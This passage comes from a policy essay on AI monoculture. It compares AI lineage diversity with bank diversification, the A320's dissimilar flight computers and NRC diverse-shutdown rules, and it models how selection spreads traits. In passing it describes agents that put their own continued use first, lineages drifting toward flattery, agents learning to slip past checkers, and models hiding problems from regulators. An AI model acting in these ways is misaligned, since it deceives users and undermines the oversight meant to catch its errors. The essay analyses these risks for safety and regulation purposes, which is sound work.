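| | Each bank's chance of failing | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds a different asset | 10% | 1% |
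| Both banks hold half of each asset | 4.6% | 4.6% |

Each bank more than halves its own risk by diversifying, but the chance that both fail rises more than fourfold. Making individual banks safer may make the whole financial system more dangerous (Harvard Gazette, *A plan for better banking*, 2011).

The same thing could happen if every hospital ran the three best AI models and accepted the majority's answer. Each hospital would probably make fewer mistakes than it would with one model, and could correctly report that it did not depend on a single supplier. But the mistakes that remained would be the same at every hospital. Andrew Sheng, then an adviser to China's banking regulator, similarly argued in *A plan for better banking* that diversifying each bank's risks "does not add up to system diversification."

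Whether this matters depends on how much worse it is for institutions to fail together than separately. Two banks with different assets average 0.2 failures a year between them, while two diversified banks average 0.092. A regulator who cared only about the number of failures would tell both banks to diversify. The dilemma that Beale and colleagues describe arises if the regulator gives extra weight to simultaneous failures, which seems reasonable when surviving institutions would take over the work of those that fail.

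Beale hoped regulators would set "systemic risk capital" so that banks' reserves reflected the danger to the whole system. An AI regulator could adapt this by requiring hospitals that use the most common combination of models to keep more backup equipment and staff.

In other models of banking, the benefits of diversification depend on how large the shocks are and how closely the banks are linked. Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez (2013), in *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk*, found that diversification becomes harmful once only about 2% of shocks come from a fat-tailed distribution, in which extremely large shocks are much more common than in a normal distribution. Banks that share their losses can bear small ones more easily, but an enormous loss can ruin them all. An AI regulator should therefore be wary of judging an arrangement by how well it handles everyday errors.

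*Bankruptcy Cascades in Interbank Markets* found that differences among simulated banks contributed to instability, although it cautions that this result depends closely on how its model works. Banks with more links to one another also suffered larger chains of bankruptcies. These banks differed in their balance sheets and lent to one another, so they are not equivalent to AI systems with separate designs that fail in different circumstances. But the result is a useful warning about AI systems that rely on each other's output. If a hospital's diagnostic model cannot work without another company's record-keeping model, a failure in either one leaves the hospital without a working diagnostic system.

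### Both dangers in one calculation

A simple model can combine the two halves of the supposed trade, though it is only an illustration because nobody knows the real probabilities. Suppose each lineage has a 2% chance of total failure each year, other lineages can take over its work, and developers repair it before the next year. A disaster happens only if every lineage fails in the same year.

| | Chance that every lineage fails in the same year, over 20 years | Chance of disastrous drift above which one lineage is safer |
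|---|---|---|
| One lineage | 33% | |
| Four lineages, a tenth of failures from a common cause | 3.9% | about 30% |
| Four lineages, six tenths of failures from a common cause | 21% | about 15% |

The last column assumes that the single lineage never drifts. With four lineages, there is some chance that selection will produce a disastrous trait that nobody corrects in time. If common causes are rare, the single lineage is safer only if that chance exceeds about 30% over the 20 years. If common causes account for 60% of failures, the threshold falls to 15%.

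These thresholds reflect how much four lineages protect the country from failures peculiar to one lineage. With only a single lineage, the country would have such failures in about 1.8% of years if common causes are rare and 0.8% if they are frequent, so four lineages are safer only if drift adds less risk than that.

Using four brands of very similar models is therefore a poor trade-off. It removes only about a third of the single lineage's risk of total failure, yet the models can still differ in ways that affect which one spreads. The six-tenths figure is plausible. In the tests of leading models described earlier, a second model repeated the first one's error about 60% of the time, though those were ordinary mistakes rather than total failures.

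Assuming that the single lineage never drifts makes it look safer than it is, because retraining can change every copy even without selection among lineages. If the single lineage had a 10% chance of going disastrously wrong in this way over the 20 years, the thresholds for the four lineages would rise from about 30% and 15% to about 37% and 24%.

Suppose each of the four lineages also has a 10% chance of drifting disastrously, independently of the others. If any one drifted lineage can cause a disaster, the chance of a disaster from drift is 34%. Four lineages are then slightly safer than one if common causes are rare, but more dangerous if common causes are frequent. If the other lineages can restrain a drifted one, so that a disaster requires three or more to drift, the chance is 0.4%, and four lineages are safer whether common causes are rare or frequent.

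The lineages may not drift independently. Lo and Zhao show that if the test used to choose improvements rewards the wrong behaviour, searching through more variants only makes the system adopt that behaviour faster. If four developers choose their next models by the same customer ratings, all four lineages could drift towards flattery, and a coalition that depended on three sound members might then have none.

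If a tenth of failures have a common cause, adding a second lineage protects a service much more than adding a third and fourth. The second reduces the 20-year chance of total failure from 33% to 4.5%. The third and fourth only reduce it to 3.9%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from common causes. They may still be useful for taking votes, or if two lineages cannot handle all the work.

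But every extra lineage adds another chance of a failure that does irreversible harm on its own. Suppose a fifth of the failures peculiar to one lineage do such harm, and that this is as bad as losing the whole service. When common causes of failure are rare, the yearly chance of either disaster is 2% for one lineage, about 0.9% for two, 1.6% for four and 7% for twenty. Two lineages are safer than one only if fewer than about half of the failures peculiar to one lineage can do irreversible harm on their own. The limit is about a quarter for four lineages and about a twentieth for twenty.

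## Keeping different designs without letting them compete to multiply

The danger of drift is a reason to avoid having several lineages only if selection can act on them, which requires heritable differences that affect how widely each is copied. Protection from shared failure comes instead from having systems that fail in different circumstances. A regulator who could keep such systems and stop any of them from multiplying at the others' expense would not have to choose between the two dangers.

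In the earlier example, agents put their own continued use first in either 10% or 30% of tasks, and selection raised the average by 0.91 percentage points in one round. Suppose a regulator instead assigns each kind to half the hospitals and lets neither half grow. Both kinds then leave the same number of copies, so the covariance in the Price equation is zero and the average stays at 20%, even though the agents are as varied as before. If one kind crashes, half the hospitals still have a working system.

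An open market can easily produce competition without different designs, such as when products compete on price and tone of voice but share a base model and its flaws.

Equalising fitness like this is hardly practical for every use of AI, but safety engineers do something very similar for a few jobs where a failure could kill people.

### Five flight computers

On the Airbus A320, certified in 1988, computers translate the pilot's stick movements into movements of the surfaces that steer the aircraft. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) describes five computers of two types, with different specifications. Thomson-CSF built two of the computers around one microprocessor, and SFENA and Aerospatiale built the other three around a different one. Each computer has a control channel and a monitoring channel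 that run different software, so the aircraft carries four software packages, although one could do the job.

If a computer's two channels disagree by too much for too long, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. One working computer is enough to fly the aircraft safely. The certification rule that Briere and colleagues quote requires only that any failure preventing safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable", and does not mention dissimilar computers. They accept that dissimilarity adds to development costs, but consider it fundamental because one shared fault could otherwise shut down all five computers. They did not treat dissimilarity as a reason to test each program less.

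Every A320 has two computers of one type and three of the other, regardless of how well each type has performed. When Airbus sells more aircraft, the numbers of both types grow at the same rate, so selection cannot change the mix.

This protects each aircraft, but not the fleet. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet suddenly departed from normal flight, and 22 people suffered minor injuries. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) reports that Airbus found a recent update to the Thomson-CSF type of computer was vulnerable to high-energy particles, which can flip a single bit of data. Airbus (2025) asked airlines to take immediate action. Industry sources told The National (2025) that the problem affected about 6,000 jets, over half of the global fleet, and that about two thirds of them needed only to go back to the previous software.

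The five computers on an A320 differ from one another, but every A320 has much the same five, just as banks that all diversify in the same way end up holding similar assets.

American investigators had not finished their work on the JetBlue incident by May 2026. Daniels suspects that the update added a function that the other channels did not check. If so, the aircraft had a differently built monitor, but it did not cover the function that went wrong.

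### A reactor's second shutdown system

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to insist on different designs against the wishes of the companies that buy them. The NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* describes the background. On 22 and 25 February 1983, one of the plant's reactors failed to shut down automatically because both of its trip breakers stayed closed when they should have opened. Operators shut it down by hand each time. The second breaker was a backup for the first, but both relied on identical parts, and poor maintenance had worn out both.

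In June 1984, the NRC adopted a rule on failures of this kind. The most common point in the 31 comments it had received from utilities was that no rule was needed. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, every boiling water reactor must have a second system for inserting its control rods. This system must be "diverse (from the reactor trip system)" from the sensor's output to the device that finally acts.

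The reactors' owners wanted to use the same trip unit, made by Rosemount, in both systems. A trip unit compares a measurement, such as the water level, with a limit and sends a signal when the reactor passes it. *Request for CRGR Review of the BWROG Appeal of the Staff Position* (Miraglia, 1990) describes the dispute. The owners argued that the trip unit was part of the sensor, which the rule lets the two systems share. They added that the systems already differed enough, partly because one acts when it loses power and the other when it receives power. They also said that using different trip units would be impracticable and would reduce the risk little, if at all.

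The NRC's staff replied that Rosemount's own documents treated the sensor and the trip unit as separate devices, and that other trip units were available at a reasonable cost. They also cited a recent change in Rosemount's manufacturing process that had produced defective units. These could fail in either power state, so the difference that the owners relied on would not have helped.

The NRC rejected the appeal in September 1990. In *Implementation of Alternate Rod Injection System (ARI) Diversity Requirements* (1991), the NRC asked the operator of one reactor to confirm in writing whether it complied.

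Rosemount's trip unit had evidently worked well enough in the main system for the owners to want it in the backup too. Successful designs can multiply this way, and the rule prevented it without the NRC having to decide which design was best. An owner could use any suitable trip unit in the main system, as long as the backup used a different one. Each reactor also has only one such backup, however well that backup performs.

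The two systems can still fail together if they share a faulty sensor. According to *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995), Canada's CANDU reactors also separate the shutdown mechanisms, each triggered by a different computer system, so the computers do not have to agree.

### Requiring different methods

Telling two teams to work separately is easier than telling them to work differently, and they may choose different methods anyway. In *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) worked out what a buyer risks by leaving that choice to chance.

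Suppose a system works if either of its two programs works, and a program is adequate if it fails less often than a set limit. Method A produces an inadequate program 10% of the time and method B 40% of the time, but the buyer does not know which method is better. In the worst case, two inadequate programs fail on the same inputs, so the pair is inadequate too.

| Methods that the two teams use | Worst-case chance of an inadequate pair |
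|---|---|
| Both use A | 1% |
| One uses A and the other uses B | 4% |
| Each tosses a coin | 6.25% |
| Both use B | 16% |

If one program must come from each method, the chance that both are inadequate is 10% × 40%, or 4%. If each team instead tosses a coin to choose its method, each program has a 25% chance of being inadequate, and the chance that both are is 25% × 25%, or 6.25%. Requiring both methods gives the lower chance whenever the two methods' figures differ, because the product of two different numbers is always smaller than the square of their average.

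Leaving the choice to the teams works better only if they tend to choose the better method. If q_A and q_B are the chances that each method produces an inadequate program, the teams must choose A with a probability above

1 / (1 + √(q_A/q_B))

which is two thirds in this example. Popov and colleagues call forced diversity robust because it guarantees one program from the better method without anyone having to know which method that is. The usual reason for requiring different methods is that they lead to different mistakes. This result holds even if they don't.

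A buyer who does know that A is better would get the lowest worst-case risk by using it twice. The result also assumes that the quality of one program gives no information about the quality of the other, which is doubtful when AI developers train on the same data. The result does not apply directly to majority votes.

The real advantage can be smaller than in the worst case. Popov and colleagues studied C and Pascal programs for a mathematical problem called Factovisors. In the worst case, 3.9% of randomly drawn pairs would have been faulty, compared with 2.1% of pairs with one program in each language. The actual figures were 2.3% and 1.6%.

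They also re-analysed Knight and Leveson's missile programs, and found that the benefit of a second program depends on which risk the buyer wants to reduce. Pairing programs from the two universities cut the average failure rate about 64-fold, but cut the chance of ever failing by a factor of only 3.5, from 78% to 22%. The smaller factor is the relevant one for an AI system whose first serious failure would be irreversible.

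Developers can use different methods and still talk to one another. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) notes that correcting the specification for every team removes one cause of shared faults but may also spread one team's view of the problem. The paper treats isolation as a matter of degree, whereas Boeing, in arguing against diverse software for the 777, seemed to see a choice between complete isolation and no diversity. AI developers face a similar decision about failure reports. If one finds that its model misreads a certain kind of X-ray, the others should know, but if they all retrain on the same corrected examples, their models will become more alike.

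### Fixed shares

The closest AI equivalent of the A320's computers would be a set of approved designs with fixed shares of the work. For example, a regulator could approve four models for hospital admissions and assign each to a quarter of the hospitals. The models could differ in their data, methods and developers, and customers' preferences would not affect each model's share.

Selection could return when the regulator revised the shares. Suppose the only designs are the 10% and 30% agents, and each year the regulator moves five percentage points of the market to whichever design hospitals prefer. If they prefer the 30% agents, the average rises from 20% to 21% in the first year, slightly more than in one round of the unregulated market. The regulator could reward good performance with money instead of a larger share, but other developers would then imitate whatever had earned the reward.

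Developers would also still choose among candidates for the next version of each design. A guaranteed share removes much of their reason to choose the most flattering candidate, but also much of their reason to choose a better one.

The sizes of the shares matter too. If one design makes errors in 1% of cases and another in 2%, splitting the work equally gives an overall error rate of 1.5%. Giving the worse design only a tenth of the work reduces this to 1.1%, but that design would then need ten times its usual capacity, rather than twice, to take over if the better one failed.

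All the approved designs would have to meet the regulator's requirements, so a mistake in those requirements could affect them all. Bishop describes a German experiment with reactor-shutdown programs in which the specification caused only 12 of 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but hardly any of those that came from the specification. Bishop therefore suggests that safety systems that do different things may make more sense than several programs that do the same thing. A hospital could, for instance, back up its admissions model with a paper procedure that the staff practise.

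### Reserves and staggered updates

A frozen reserve is a model that is kept ready for emergencies but has no ordinary users. Nobody retrains it or copies it to new customers, so neither selection nor transmission changes it. The A320's previous software served much the same purpose in November 2025. But an earlier version of the same model protects only against flaws that developers have introduced since. A reserve from another lineage may also protect against older flaws.

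A reserve can stop working without anyone noticing. Briere and colleagues describe, for example, a monitoring channel whose failure becomes apparent only when the channel it monitors also fails. Partly for this reason, flight computers typically test themselves at least once a day. Suppose a reserve model has a 1% chance each month of becoming unusable, perhaps because the hospital has changed the format of its records. If staff test it once a year, there is about a 6% chance that it won't work when they need it. Testing it every month reduces that chance to about 0.5%.

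Frozen models also become outdated. A reserve from three years ago will lack information about new drugs, so the regulator will have to replace it periodically. If the replacement is always the most popular model of the day, the reserve will have whatever traits the market has selected. Every hospital will also depend on the same mechanism for switching to the reserve, and on somebody noticing that the main model has failed.

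Staggered updates keep an old and a new version in use together for a while. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to 1% of its customers, the crashes would have been obvious within minutes and the other 99% would have kept working. Flaws that rarely show up are harder to catch. The flaw in the earlier example caused ten harmful answers a day, and developers needed to see 50 to recognise it. In a trial with 1% of the requests, seeing 50 would take 500 days.

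The variation in a staggered update is temporary, and it does not help against flaws that both versions share. It can also allow selection between the versions. If the developer keeps whichever version customers rate higher, the more flattering one may win, just as it might in an open market. A developer can reduce this danger by using the trial only to look for harm. Urgent repairs have to reach everyone at once, so the developer also needs a way to bypass the stages, and a faulty update could reach everyone by the same route.

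### Checkers that do not share the work

The A320's monitoring channel can cut off the controlling channel, but the two have different jobs. An AI checker could similarly be able to stop an agent's work but not do it. The checker would protect only against the agent's errors that it can detect, so it should come from a different lineage or, preferably, work in a different way. For example, a simple program that rejects any dose above a fixed limit does not share a language model's misunderstandings.

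If a system can stop safely, two designs can be safer than three. Suppose each design has a 90% chance of having no serious faults. Bishop pessimistically assumes that faulty designs all fail in the same way. A majority vote among three designs is then unsafe if at least two are faulty, and the chance of that is 2.8%. A pair that stops whenever its members disagree is unsafe only if both are faulty, and the chance of that is 1%.

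The disadvantage is unnecessary stops. There is an 18% chance that exactly one member of the pair is faulty, and its errors will then interrupt work that the other is doing correctly. A reactor can usually shut down safely when this happens. A hospital can pass disputed cases to a doctor, but only if it has enough doctors.

Like inspections, checking favours whatever gets past it. If the developer trains the next agent on accepted work, the only harmful examples it learns from will be the ones the checker missed, and after several rounds the agents may get better at getting past the checker. Developers could instead keep the checker's verdicts out of training and use a second checker for occasional audits. If software companies choose the checker, those in a hurry will prefer one that approves more, and if they all choose the same one, they will all miss the same errors.

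### One system built from several algorithms

The shared score that did best in Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations came from an ensemble, a single system that combines several algorithms, in this case by averaging their estimates. They point out that a well-designed ensemble can always do at least as well as the separate algorithms, because it could reproduce their decisions.

The algorithms inside an ensemble can still fail in different circumstances, but customers cannot choose among them, so the market cannot select one over another. Selection returns if the ensemble adjusts how much weight it gives each algorithm. Suppose two algorithms start with equal weight, and the one with better user ratings gains 20% relative to the other in each round. After twelve rounds it has about 90% of the weight, the same share that the 30% agents reached in the open market. Fixed weights would prevent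 this, but the ensemble could not then stop using an algorithm that had become unreliable.

How the ensemble combines the answers also matters. Averaging is best if errors follow a normal distribution, as in Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, but one very large error can distort an average. If four algorithms put a patient's risk at 10% and a faulty one puts it at 100%, the average is 28%, while the median is still 10%.

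Every customer depends on the software that combines the answers, and any errors that survive the averaging reach every customer at once. An ensemble is therefore a better defence against mistakes in individual cases than against outages. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that an ensemble would always be practical, because someone has to pay for every algorithm in it. If one algorithm uses a personality test and another uses social media, each may add so little to the other that a central developer would not bother with both. AI models trained on nearly the same data could add even less, and a hospital would still have to run them all for every patient.

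### Who pays, and who decides

All these arrangements cost money, and even the nuclear industry does not have to use diversity everywhere. The NRC approved a more flexible policy for digital systems in May 2023, according to its *Digital Instrumentation and Control*. Under the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, an applicant can rely on other measures against common causes of failure if it shows that they are adequate. If it cannot, and the risk is significant, it must provide a different means of protection, which can be an operator acting by hand, as happened successfully at Salem.

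The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) still warns that identical copies of software may make a system vulnerable, and that most digital systems are too complex to test fully. AI models are far more complex than reactor controls, so measures other than diversity will be harder to justify for them. But a regulator could reasonably follow the NRC in requiring diversity only where a shared failure would be very serious, which would exclude systems such as a chatbot that recommends films.

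A more fundamental objection is that fixed shares do not keep designs different. Four developers with a quarter of the hospitals each could still train on the same data and copy one another's methods until their designs were nearly the same. The regulator could require different data or methods, as Popov and colleagues' result suggests, but this requirement would be harder to enforce than the rule about trip units, because an inspector can look up who made a trip unit but has to test two AI models to find out whether they fail in different circumstances. Because the errors of leading models coincide so closely, a useful second design for the most critical work may have to be something other than a large language model.

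The best design will also attract customers whatever the official shares are. A hospital that has to use the second-best model will ask why its patients should get worse care, and some of its doctors will probably use the better one unofficially. Hedden and Raghavan think that free choice does limited damage. They cite a result that when firms choose freely between shared and independent ranking methods, the outcome is at least half as good as the best possible one. But the outcome in that result is the quality of the people hired, and a hospital gains much less than a firm from choosing differently from its neighbours.

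A rule like the NRC's would be a compromise. Each hospital could choose its main model freely, but its backup would have to come from a different lineage. If 80% of hospitals chose the same main model, other developers would still supply all their backups. Selection would continue among the main models, though, and if hospitals preferred a flattering one, most of them would use it every day.

This rule would also give the regulator less power than fixed shares would. An official who sets shares can ruin a developer or demand a change to every approved design, and Naam's warning about concentrated power applies to that official as much as to a dominant laboratory. Developers whose income depended on officials would have good reason to build whatever pleased them. The traits officials liked would then spread, and these might include hiding problems from the officials themselves.

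Procedures can limit this power somewhat. The reactor owners could appeal, and the NRC's staff had to answer their arguments in writing. But the appeal stayed within the NRC and took 13 months to settle a disagreement about one component. AI developers can release several new versions of a model in that time.
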